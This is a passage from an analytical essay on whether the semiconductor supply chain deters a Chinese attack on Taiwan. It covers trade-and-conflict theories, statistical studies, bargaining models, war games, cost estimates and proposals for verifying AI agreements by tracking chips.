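China also has less to lose from invading Taiwan than it once did, because American rules now keep TSMC from making advanced AI processors for most Chinese customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing competition over advanced AI, concludes that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than China's. China would still lose Taiwanese chips for phones and many other products.

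Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) argues that the belief that Taiwan's chip industry protects it probably contributed to the island's low defence spending, which would make it easier to conquer.

### Protection from TSMC's suppliers

In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), Pham and Scholten argue that TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers protects Taiwan. Its most advanced production lines need Dutch machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals. An invader would capture none of these, and the governments that control them would withhold them. If TSMC needed nothing from abroad, Pham and Scholten argue, its factories would be a reason to invade. They therefore think the silicon shield argument is wrong about the mechanism, and they call the arrangement they describe the "silicon testudo", after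 the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. They extend their argument to other strategic goods whose foreign inputs a conqueror could not seize.

McKinney had already objected to relying on the suppliers. Chinese engineers have achieved more with DUV machines than many experts expected, and they might get captured factories working well enough with time. McKinney argues that telling China the factories would be useless without foreign help almost invites it to take them and try. Pham and Scholten can reply that China is unlikely to have its own working EUV machine before 2030. That is a good answer if China wants to compete with TSMC commercially, but a weaker one if it wants a modest number of chips for its army and does not mind waste.

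The testudo takes away one reward for invading, but a government that invades for the sake of national unity is not seeking that reward. Better engineering would not change this. To restrain such a government, the suppliers would have to threaten something it already has, such as the factories in mainland China that still need foreign parts.

### Dependence as vulnerability

The realists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin argued instead that mutual dependence makes conflict more likely. In their view, a state that relies on foreign suppliers is vulnerable because no higher authority can make those suppliers keep their promises. The review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* explains that, in realist theory, such a state may try to seize the resources and markets it needs to be self-sufficient.

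But force is only one way to escape dependence, and usually a bad one. ASML, for example, prepared for Chinese mineral controls by planning for a magnet shortage. China has responded to American controls mainly by subsidizing its own industry. Force works only on goods an army can capture, and taking Taiwan would not give China Zeiss's mirrors or the light sources made in San Diego. A realist could answer that a state may fight to keep goods from its rival even if it cannot use them itself.

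### Copeland's trade expectations theory

The political scientist Dale Copeland tried to reconcile the two schools in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that dependence encourages peace when leaders expect trade to continue, and war when they expect others to cut them off. Copeland applied the theory to Russia and China in *When Trade Leads to War* (2022).

 Copeland's 2022 essay treats both countries as evidence of how little interdependence can guarantee.

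A simplified calculation shows how the theory works. Let p be the probability that trade continues, B the gain if it does, and C the loss if suppliers cut the country off after it has come to rely on them. The expected value of staying at peace is:

E = p × B − (1 − p) × C

Suppose the benefit of trade (B) is 100, the loss from being cut off (C) is 150, and leaders expect a war to leave the country 20 worse off. If they think trade has a 90% chance of continuing, peace is worth 75, which is better than war. If they put the chance at 40%, peace is worth −50, and war looks like the smaller loss. War becomes the better choice when the chance of trade continuing (p) falls below 52%, even if the amount of trade has not changed. The numbers are invented, but they show why a supplier that wants peace has to convince the buyer that sales will continue, as well as selling today.

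The United States has done this badly, as its reversals on design software and the H200 show. Pham and Scholten recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them.

A government's expectations partly reflect its own plans, which is a problem for the theory, including in its best-known test case. Leaders who intend to attack a neighbour have good reason to expect an embargo, so their pessimism may result from the decision to fight rather than cause it.

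### The oil embargo of 1941

Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Washington froze Japan's assets, and the officials who ran the freeze effectively stopped oil sales. Britain and the Dutch authorities in the East Indies took similar steps. Japan's navy had enough oil for perhaps two years. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, partly to protect its planned seizure of the East Indies' oil fields.

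The investor Ray Dalio told Bloomberg that "chips is like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023). ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII* also compares the encirclement of Japan with the chip controls, and calls leaders' feeling that time is running out "temporal claustrophobia".

But Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and the embargo was a response to its expansion. A defender of Copeland could reply that Western countries began raising trade barriers in 1930, a year before Japan seized Manchuria. Both accounts may be partly right. According to ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, Japan mainly wanted self-reliance, the United States thought this was incompatible with the order it wanted, and each government misunderstood the other.

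The comparison with chips is weak in several ways:

- A navy burns its oil, but a data centre's chips keep working after an embargo.
- Japan could capture oil fields, but China cannot capture a supply chain spread over several continents.
- The embargo stopped nearly all of Japan's oil imports, while China makes many chips itself and can still buy most foreign ones.
- China has a far larger economy than Japan had, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals.
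- China and the United States both have nuclear weapons.

Another difference is that Japan's position got worse every month, while China's chip industry is improving, which gives Beijing a reason to wait. China's situation would be more like Japan's if its leaders came to believe that falling even a few years behind in AI could leave the country behind permanently.

### Fear of a decisive lead in AI

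If advanced AI could give one country lasting military superiority, and the country with the most computing power will probably gain it first, a rival denied chips by that country may prefer a dangerous confrontation now to defeat later. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage a rival's AI projects if the rival appears to be seeking dominance.

Taiwan would be an obvious target, since all of Rubin's processors come from there. Mutual dependence would not protect the factories from an attacker that only wanted to stop them, because such an attacker would not care whether it could run them.

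An attack on Taiwan would not close the gap quickly, though. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output has about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei's. If Taiwan's factories stopped, Huawei would need about 26 years at its present rate to match that output, or more than two and a half years at ten times the rate. Huawei would also probably lose foreign parts and servicing.

A government that expected decisive AI within a year or two might still want to halt its rival's progress, but that is a poor reason to attack Taiwan. Stopping new chips would help only if the rival could not build it with the chips it already had, and nobody knows how many it would need. Frightened leaders may not take this into account.

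### The dilemma of self-sufficiency

Pham and Scholten compare the pursuit of self-sufficiency to a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself leave everyone less safe. If China learns to make its own advanced chips, it loses less by invading Taiwan. If the United States can make them at home, it loses less by letting Taiwan fall. Each policy is sensible on its own, but together they weaken China's reasons not to invade and the United States' reasons to intervene. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2023) expressed a similar worry about American subsidies for chip factories.

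Peacetime export controls weaken the threat of a later cutoff because a state cannot withhold the same goods twice. If China gains 100 from foreign chip technology and controls have already taken away 60, it can lose only another 40 by launching an invasion. McKinney argues that supporters of wider controls do not seem to understand this.

Matthew Pottinger, a former American deputy national security adviser, argues in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* that export controls can keep China dependent on foreign chips. He proposes letting China buy most chips while denying it the tools and components to make them. He wants to stop China from gaining the kind of power over chips that OPEC countries have had over oil. He also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that foreign dependence on China's supply chains should form a "countermeasure and deterrent capability". Xi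 wants other countries to depend more on China and China to depend less on them, which would give China more leverage and less reason for restraint.

Whether controls preserve or end dependence varies by product. Pottinger's strategy is more convincing for lithography, where China is still years from a replacement, while McKinney's warning is more convincing for etching, where Chinese toolmakers are catching up.

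Pham and Scholten admit that their advice assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects most of that risk to fall before 2030 might reasonably prefer a technological lead now. Pham and Scholten also approve of spreading production among allies, including TSMC's factories in Arizona, and object mainly to copying the whole chain inside one country. The United States is far from doing that, so its new factories have probably weakened restraint very little.

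### The case for depending less

Russia supplied around 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021. Many European politicians had hoped that this trade would restrain Moscow, but Russia invaded Ukraine anyway and then cut gas deliveries to put pressure on Europe. European governments paid very high prices, found other suppliers and kept supporting Ukraine.

Luck and Meissner accept that such dangers justify building spare capacity for particular goods. They object to reducing trade in all goods, because they think trade in general makes conflict less likely. Most stages of the chip supply chain are narrow enough to qualify for their exception.

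Cutting ties can also make a threat more believable. ESSEC Knowledge's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest* describes a model by the economists Besancenot and Vranceanu in which two powers with linked economies dispute a territory:

1. War would cost both of them dearly, so the attacker expects the defender to accept a bad compromise.
2. The defender reduces trade in advance, at a cost to itself.
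3. It now has less to lose by fighting, so its threat to resist is credible.
4. The attacker may therefore hold back.

With full information, decoupling works this way only when economic ties are moderate. If the economies are hardly connected, war would disrupt little trade even without decoupling. If they are very closely connected, separating them does too much economic damage. When the attacker does not know how much the defender values the territory, decoupling also signals resolve. But a less committed defender can decouple too, so the risk of war remains.

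This model and the self-sufficiency dilemma have opposite implications for building chip factories in the United States. Pham and Scholten fear that a United States with its own chips would care less about defending Taiwan. In Besancenot and Vranceanu's model, having its own chips would make it easier for the United States to defend Taiwan. Which effect is stronger depends on whether fighting would keep the chips coming. If American forces could keep TSMC running, dependence would be a reason to fight. If any war would stop production, dependence would be a reason to prevent war, but also to settle quickly once one began. The second case seems more likely, because the factories need steady power, imports and foreign engineers. American factories may therefore strengthen deterrence, provided that Washington has other reasons to care about Taiwan.

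### Threatening to destroy the factories

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst told them that China's military aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. They therefore want to deter China by making victory do it more harm than it would be worth, without threatening a war between great powers.

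McKinney and Harris's best-known proposal is that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invades. An automatic mechanism could carry out the threat, and the United States could plan to evacuate the engineers. Taiwan could also announce plans to fire missiles at chip factories in mainland China, while the United States and its allies prepared to cut off chip exports. They cite Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron mines to discourage a German invasion in the Second World War.

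They do not think this would be enough on its own. To make war worse for China and peace easier to accept, Taiwan would also have to prepare for a long resistance, and Washington would have to assure Beijing that it does not support Taiwanese independence.

Sacks replies that the proposal is unnecessary, because the United States could disable the factories by withholding parts and support. Sacks also argues that it helps Chinese propagandists tell Taiwan's people that America would sacrifice them, which could weaken their will to resist. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, and recommends a chip embargo on China instead. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, warned that destroying the factories would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year.

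McKinney answers that an invasion would do enormous economic damage anyway, and that the threat deters only if the loss is certain and permanent. Some American officials also want to keep China from controlling the factories. Data Center Dynamics reports that Elbridge Colby, before Trump nominated him to run Pentagon policy, repeatedly argued for destroying them if China invaded.

The hardest problem is making the threat to destroy the factories credible, because once an invasion had succeeded, carrying it out would ruin Taiwan's own people and save nothing. An automatic trigger would address this but could go off by mistake. McKinney now prefers the reported ability to shut down EUV machines remotely, which is reversible and partly under Dutch control. But only 15 fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and China could cut them before the shutdown command arrived.

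McKinney estimates that destroying the factories would improve deterrence only marginally, which seems right. The suppliers could already make the factories much less useful, so destruction would mainly prevent a slow Chinese recovery.

### Invasion, blockade, economic coercion and racing

These arguments apply best to an invasion, which would put the factories at risk and give foreign governments a clear reason to act. Even then, Chinese leaders would also weigh other considerations.

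China could instead blockade Taiwan, stopping its fuel and exports without landing a soldier, then lift the blockade once it had a political deal. It would not need to run the factories, so the testudo's main argument does not apply. Threatening to destroy them also makes little sense, since that would stop the same exports China was trying to stop. Foreign governments might also press Taiwan to settle so that chip exports could resume. Pham and Scholten reply that disruption in Taiwan would spread through the whole chain, giving other states strong reasons to act against China. That is true, but those states would have to agree quickly on what to do. A Hoover Institution plan for a Taiwan crisis argues that having no visible economic plan could itself make an attack more likely.

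Political and economic pressure short of a blockade is even harder to deter. Picarsic (2025) urges the United States to diversify its own chip supply and to prepare for China to seek control of Taiwan through influence rather than naval force. Mutual dependence gives states the means to apply such pressure. It may also limit how far they go, as the 2025 truce suggests, but it did not stop Washington and Beijing from putting economic pressure on each other.

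Mutual dependence has done little to restrain the AI race between the United States and China. Neither country loses enough to stop developing AI when the other withholds supplies, and each new restriction gives the government it targets another reason to think it is in a race.

### Using the chain together

States could also use the narrow supply chain to check compliance with an AI agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how the United States and China might verify limits on training very large models. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips rather than search for secret data centres, because few places make the chips and companies can train a model across many smaller sites.

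The procedure would have several steps:

1. Governments declare the AI chips they have, and inspectors check the count. Monitors at factories record new chips.
2. Cameras, or devices in the chips that report their location, show whether any have moved.
3. Inspectors identify which data centres could take part in a forbidden training run.
4. Those data centres account for how their chips spend their time, until too few hours are left unexplained for a violation.

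Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but the technical methods need more work. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and a government would not want foreign inspectors to see its models or data. One way round this is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that they can answer users' questions but cannot train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible, but only with strong political will.

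Export controls keep chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to take part in monitoring, but they also encourage China to build a separate supply chain. Monitoring TSMC would reveal nothing about processors from Huawei's own factories, so Beijing would have to admit inspectors there, and Washington would have to accept them in American data centres. Smuggled chips would also be a problem, because inspectors can track only chips that someone has declared or recorded at the factory.

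## Statistical studies, models and war games on dependence and war

Countries that trade heavily with each other seldom fight, but this does not prove that trade restrains them. Peace may also cause trade, because friendly governments sign trade agreements and wars destroy trade. To separate the two effects, researchers need something that changed how much countries traded but was unrelated to how well they got on.

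### Air routes as a natural experiment

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, found such a change in the spread of air transport. They studied pairs of countries around the world from 1962 to 2014, a period when long-range jets and dedicated freighters made flying goods much cheaper. How much a pair gained depended on geography. Luck and Meissner's article for CSIS gives the example of Lithuania and Iraq, which are 14,000 kilometres apart by sea but less than 3,000 by air. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aircraft made little difference to their trade. (Meissner is also one of the study's four authors.)

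The method has two steps:

1. Use each pair's sea and air distances, and the improvement in aviation, to predict how much its trade should have grown.
2. Check whether conflict fell more in the pairs with more predicted growth.

No government chose the shape of the coastlines, so friendship between two countries cannot explain the predicted part of their trade.

Feng and colleagues estimate that doubling the trade between two countries reduces their chance of a military conflict by about 30%, for example from 1% a year to about 0.7%. They also find that when countries trade more, the conflicts that still happen are less intense, and governments are less likely to regard each other as strategic rivals.

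The opening of Soviet airspace in 1985 provided a second test. Airlines flying between Western Europe and East Asia had made long detours, often through Alaska. Once they could cross Siberia, trade rose sharply between the countries whose flights became shorter, and the estimated effect on conflict was similar to that in the first test. This second test is probably weaker, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the same year and the Cold War began to thaw.

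Both tests also assume that air routes affect conflict only through trade, but aircraft carry people too. Shorter flights across the Soviet Union increased trade even in goods that normally go by ship, probably because buyers and sellers could meet more easily. If such contact also makes countries friendlier, part of the 30% comes from travel rather than trade.

### Why the 30% may not hold for a few withheld inputs

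Suppose two countries trade $500 billion of goods a year, and one of them stops selling the other $10 billion of AI chips. If the study's estimate applied to changes of any size, the new risk of conflict would be:

new risk = old risk × (new trade / old trade)^−0.515

If the exponent is set so that doubling trade cuts the risk by 30%, halving trade would raise the risk by 43%, but losing $10 billion out of $500 billion would raise it by only about 1%. A country that had just lost its supply of advanced processors would probably consider the loss more serious than its 2% share of trade suggests.

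The estimate counts every dollar of trade equally. In a study of total trade, $10 billion of ordinary steel exports would count for ten times as much as $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics, but Pham and Scholten argue that the country exporting the steel is far more vulnerable than the one exporting the optics.

An export ban also differs from a long sea route because it is deliberate. Feng and colleagues could measure the effect of trade only by finding changes that had no political cause. A ban has a political cause, and it may make the target expect more bans. Copeland considers that expectation the dangerous part. The 30% figure is therefore better evidence about cutting trade in general, for instance through tariffs on all goods, than about withholding EUV machines or HBM.

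The study suits chips in one respect, because they are light, valuable and usually travel by air, and aviation helped trade in such goods most. But its data end in 2014, five years before the Dutch withheld an EUV machine from China.

### Comparing crises by where the inputs come from

In their own study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence*, Pham and Scholten try to take account of what countries trade. They cover all international crises and examine which ones escalated. An early version from 2023 introduced the main new variable, the use of foreign inputs in traded goods.

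The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that occur together with an outcome. The researcher decides whether each condition was present in each crisis, then groups the crises that have the same combination. The table uses invented numbers to show how this works.

| Much trade | Many foreign inputs | Crises | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 1 |
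| Yes | No | 10 | 6 |
| No | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| No | No | 20 | 12 |

Of the 15 crises with many foreign inputs, 13 did not escalate. This gives the rule "many foreign inputs, no escalation" a consistency of 87%, above the 80% that researchers often require. The rule holds whether trade is high or low, so the researcher can drop trade from it. Real studies use more conditions and often allow partial membership, so that a country can score 0.7 on a condition, for example.

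Pham and Scholten conclude that trade through value chains promotes peace on the whole, which supports their warning about self-sufficiency. Their study is more relevant to chips than any study of total trade. But the method does not estimate how much a given change in foreign inputs alters the risk of escalation, and moving the line between "many" and "few" can change the result. The study also starts with countries that are already in a crisis, so it would miss the effect if dependence on foreign inputs causes crises, for example by giving governments something to withhold.

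They illustrate the mechanism with the semiconductor supply chain. Their argument could explain why China has not invaded Taiwan, but so could deterrence by American forces or a Chinese belief that waiting will improve its position. This single case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Does trade restrain authoritarian governments?

Ito's *Trade and War, Revisited* finds that trade is associated with peace between pairs of democracies, but that the link is weak or almost absent when one side is authoritarian. This matters for chips because China, an authoritarian state, is among the countries most likely to fight over Taiwan. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are all democracies and were unlikely to fight each other anyway.

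The air-route study seems to conflict with Ito's result. It found the largest reductions in risk in East and South-East Asia, with China and Myanmar among the countries that benefited most. This may be because their trade grew quickly, rather than because each dollar of trade restrained them more. If so, the two studies disagree less than they appear to, but Ito's result is still a good reason not to apply a worldwide average to China.

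Researchers also disagree about whether trade with the rest of the world makes war between two countries less likely. The Cato Institute's *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?*, a summary of work by the economists Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun, reports that trade between two countries matters more for peace when they are neighbours, while openness to global trade matters more when they are far apart. On that evidence, China's purchases from ASML and Tokyo Electron might make it less likely to fight the United States.

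But a country with many trading partners can also replace what it loses by fighting one of them. *Come sail your ships around me* (2026), an article about shipping in wartime, suggests that the threat of disrupted trade may deter less in a world that is still globalized. The argument is stronger for goods that can be shipped from elsewhere than for EUV machines.

*Microchips and sneakers* argues that trade in strategic goods can stop promoting peace if the weaker country gets better at turning its gains into military power. Selling AI chips to China gives it more to lose in a war, but may also help its armed forces. The article limits this claim to countries that are not already extremely unequal in power, and the United States and China fit that description well enough.

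Dependence on scarce inputs can also make a dispute worse without bringing it close to war. *Global Value Chains, Risk Perception, and Economic Statecraft*, a paper from IGCC, a University of California institute, argues that the more dependent country often takes riskier steps because it fears losing more. Its example is South Korea after Japan restricted exports of chip chemicals in 2019. The dispute spread to defence that August, when Seoul announced that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, although it changed its mind in November. The two countries stayed at peace, but Ito's result would have led one to expect calm, since both were democracies with deep trade ties and a common ally.

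### A model of bargaining between the United States and China

Statistical studies describe average effects across many countries. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) instead models one pair, the United States and China, to estimate how trade affects their bargaining and their risk of war. It expresses the opportunity cost of war as a percentage of a country's consumption.

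In the model, the two countries have a dispute that they can settle if one makes a concession to the other. Both would do better on the whole with a settlement, but each leader has private information about how bad a war would be for their country. They bargain as follows:

1. Each leader announces a cost of war. A leader who announces a low cost seems more willing to fight and can demand more.
2. If the two announced costs add up to more than zero, the countries stay at peace. The one with the higher announced cost concedes half the difference.
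3. If the total is zero or less, talks fail and war follows.

A leader who bluffs too much may therefore start a war that nobody wanted. When each country's opportunity cost of war is 14.4% of consumption, about the model's figure for the United States in 2014, a leader does best to announce two-thirds of the true cost minus 2.4 percentage points. If the true cost is 6% for both countries, each leader announces a cost of 1.6% and they settle. If it is 3% for both, each announces −0.4%, falsely claiming that their country would gain from war, and they fight even though both lose.

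The chance of a peaceful settlement is:

s = ((OCW₁ + OCW₂) / η)²

OCW₁ and OCW₂ are the two countries' opportunity costs of war, and η measures how uncertain their leaders are about each other. If the two costs add up to more than η, peace is certain. The average concession is half the difference between the two costs, and the country with the higher cost makes it.

#### What the model finds

Mayer and colleagues applied the model to trade data for 1995 to 2020. They estimated that in the mid-1990s China stood to lose more from a war than the United States did, so it had to make concessions worth 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace. As the United States bought more from China, the difference in potential losses narrowed, and by 2015 the concession had disappeared. These concessions are the model's estimate of China's weaker bargaining position and were not observed. A real concession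 might be a promise about territory or access to a waterway.

They then modelled a heavier US tax on Chinese goods. A 25% rise in the cost of selling to the United States cuts China's sales there from $556 billion to $192 billion. War becomes less costly for both countries, and the chance of a peaceful settlement falls by about three percentage points. They call this the fragmentation paradox, because a country that protects itself from the cost of war makes war more likely.

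In the model, a tariff increase of 13% would maximize US consumption if the United States ignored the risk of war, but the best increase is 8% once that risk is included. A tariff can benefit a large country in such models because foreign sellers lower their prices. Decoupling also brings a geopolitical gain only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully has fallen to about 70%, and the best tariff increase returns to 13% only when that chance is below 60%. The paradox therefore applies to a fairly safe world, and someone who already sees a 30% or 40% chance of war in a dispute could reasonably choose to cut ties.

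#### How much depends on the assumptions

For their main results, Mayer and colleagues assumed that peace was certain in 2018 rather than estimating how likely it was, and they set η at exactly the level where any fall in the cost of war would make peace less certain. Suppose the combined cost is 28.8 points and decoupling lowers it by 0.4. If η is 28.8, the chance of peace falls to (28.4 / 28.8)², or 97%. If η is 27, peace remains certain and decoupling adds no risk of war. Mayer and colleagues say the right value of η should come from diplomats and intelligence agencies, and they test less peaceful settings but not safer ones.

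The model also assumes that war reduces each side's output by 13%, an average from past wars, and that every other country stays neutral. Trade accounts for only about 1.3 percentage points of the 14.4% that Americans would lose. The model excludes nuclear weapons, and the results above leave out territorial prizes and leaders who enjoy fighting.

AI chips barely appear in the model. Its trade data group products into broad industries, so EUV machines fall under the same heading as ordinary machinery, and buyers in the model can switch between countries' products within an industry. The model also restricts what China can sell, while US chip controls have mainly restricted what China can buy. But one of its results still applies to chips and supports McKinney's complaint that wide export controls in peacetime leave less to threaten China with later.

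### Russia, Ukraine and sanctions that depend on war

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, applied almost the same model to a war that did happen, between Russia and Ukraine. This time they used estimates of the actual damage, about 31% of GDP for Ukraine and less than 0.2% for Russia. They assumed that peace was certain in 1995, because Russia had promised in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders.

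After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia. In the model, the cut reduced Ukraine's losses in a full-scale war by nearly two percentage points of consumption but raised the probability of such a war by more than five percentage points. The researchers then tested sanctions by the countries that later imposed them, with the following results for 2021.

| Sanctions announced in 2021 | Chance of peace |
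|---|---|
| None beyond those already in force | 94% |
| The 2022 package, only if Russia invades | 97.5% |
| The 2024 package, only if Russia invades | Nearly 100% |
| The same packages, whether or not Russia invades | Slightly below 94% |

Sanctions that apply whether or not Russia goes to war do not deter it, because it cannot avoid them by staying at peace. They also push Russia to rely on its own products, so it has less to lose in a war. For chips, this suggests that governments would deter an invasion of Taiwan better by threatening to cut off parts and servicing if China attacks than by cutting them off now. The threat works only if Beijing believes it, and the model assumes that the target does.

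There are good reasons to be cautious about the simulation, which put the chance of war at only 6% in the year before the invasion. Its estimate depends on the two countries' combined cost of war, so Ukraine's greater independence, which lowers its cost, raises the risk as much as an equal fall in Russia's cost would. That makes sense if Ukraine's new confidence led it to refuse concessions, but not if Russia had decided to invade whatever Ukraine offered. Ukraine also cut its trade because Russia had already attacked it, so the higher risk after 2014 probably had more to do with Russian aims than with Ukrainian imports. The sanctions result is more useful than the historical one because it depends less on why Ukraine's trade fell.

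### War games over Taiwan

In a war game, people play the part of governments and respond to each other's moves, while umpires or fixed rules decide what happens. Two American research organisations have built exercises around chips. CNAS, a security think tank, published one in 2022 about competition for Taiwan's chip industry. RAND, which does much of its research for the American government, published a study in 2023 of a Chinese attempt to take control of Taiwan. RAND concluded that the United States and its partners had no good short-term way to replace the island's advanced chips.

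The most detailed public games concern the fighting itself. In 2023 researchers at CSIS published 24 games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. Teams moved forces on a map, and rules based on military data and history decided the losses. China failed to conquer Taiwan in most of the games, although the United States and Japan usually lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. These results weaken McKinney and Harris's case for threatening to destroy TSMC, because that case assumes China would probably win. However, the outcome depended on Taiwan resisting and the United States joining the fight immediately.

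A second CSIS project, published in 2025, ran 26 games about a blockade of Taiwan. Most fixed how far each side could escalate, but five let the players decide. Energy was Taiwan's greatest weakness. Its natural gas ran out in about ten days if no ships got through, and its coal lasted several weeks. Electricity supply could then fall so low that manufacturing, including chipmaking, had to stop. In the most violent game, the players attacked targets in mainland China, Japan and Guam.

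The blockade war games support the view that fighting for Taiwan would not maintain its supply of chips. Even a successful American convoy operation would bring in fuel for homes and hospitals before it restored the steady power that a chip factory needs.

None of these military games can test whether chips deter China, because they begin after Beijing has decided to act. The people who play China are also mostly American experts, who may know its forces well but misjudge how much its leaders value TSMC. Running a game 26 times reduces the role of luck, but it does not correct a wrong assumption built into every run.

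### What a blockade or war would cost

Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, even before sanctions or a military response. Most of this was revenue that companies would lose without Taiwanese chips. Bloomberg Economics published higher estimates in January 2024. The table shows the output losses it expected in the first year.

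| | Blockade | War involving the United States |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5% | 10.2% |
| Taiwan | 12.2% | 40% |
| China | 8.9% | 16.7% |
| United States | 3.3% | 6.7% |

Bloomberg Economics estimates the loss from a war at about $10 trillion. Rhodium counted mainly the trade and production that a blockade would directly interrupt, while Bloomberg also modelled sanctions and falling financial markets, so their figures are not directly comparable. Both sets of estimates predate the recent boom in AI spending, so the chip part of the loss would probably be larger today.

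Other estimates of the damage are less precise. The Council on Foreign Relations expects a blockade or invasion to cost trillions of dollars and cause a worldwide depression. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in a report on Malaysia's place in the chip supply chain, cite an industry source who thinks a conflict that damaged key parts of the chain could set the world economy back at least 20 years. This is one person's guess, and it is hard to reconcile with the other estimates unless the factories and their engineers were permanently lost.

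The Bloomberg figures would also change the result of the American bargaining model. Mayer and colleagues found that war would be almost equally costly for China and the United States, so neither had to concede much. In Bloomberg's scenario, China loses ten points more than the United States. If consumption fell in line with output, China would concede about 5% of consumption under the model's formula, 25 times as much as in the mid-1990s. The finding that China's disadvantage has disappeared therefore depends on what kind of war the two countries expect.

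CFR thinks China would almost certainly attack anyway if Taiwan formally declared independence. The loss estimates don't measure how much loss Chinese leaders would accept over Taiwan.

### Why nobody has observed a war over chips

The bargaining model and the air-route study both favour keeping trade, but they are not independent confirmations, because Mayer and colleagues assume that a higher cost of war makes peace more likely, and Feng and colleagues provide evidence for something close to that assumption. The clearest practical agreement is between the Russian simulation and Pham and Scholten. Both recommend that governments keep valuable goods flowing in peacetime so that they have something to withhold in a war. The strongest disagreement is over whether any of this works on an authoritarian government, and better data on chips would not settle it.

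Studies of military conflict also leave out other forms of hostility, such as sanctions. In *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026) used reports of world events to build a monthly measure of hostility between countries, separating fighting and military threats from sanctions and ordinary diplomatic quarrels. Weighted by trade, the share of hostility connected with sanctions nearly doubled over the past decade. They estimate that worsening relations have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. If governments now restrict exports where they might once have sent warships, a decline in military conflict is partly a shift from one form of hostility to another.

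No study can compare wars over chips with similar disputes that stayed peaceful, because no war has been fought over chips. The United States and China have not fought each other since the Korean War, and the other countries that control the main stages of the supply chain are mostly American allies. There has been no war over Taiwan in the seven years since the Dutch withheld the EUV machine, but this is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the risk had been 35% in each year, independent from year to year, there would have been a 5% chance of seven years without war. A much lower risk is more plausible on other grounds, such as the military balance and nuclear weapons.
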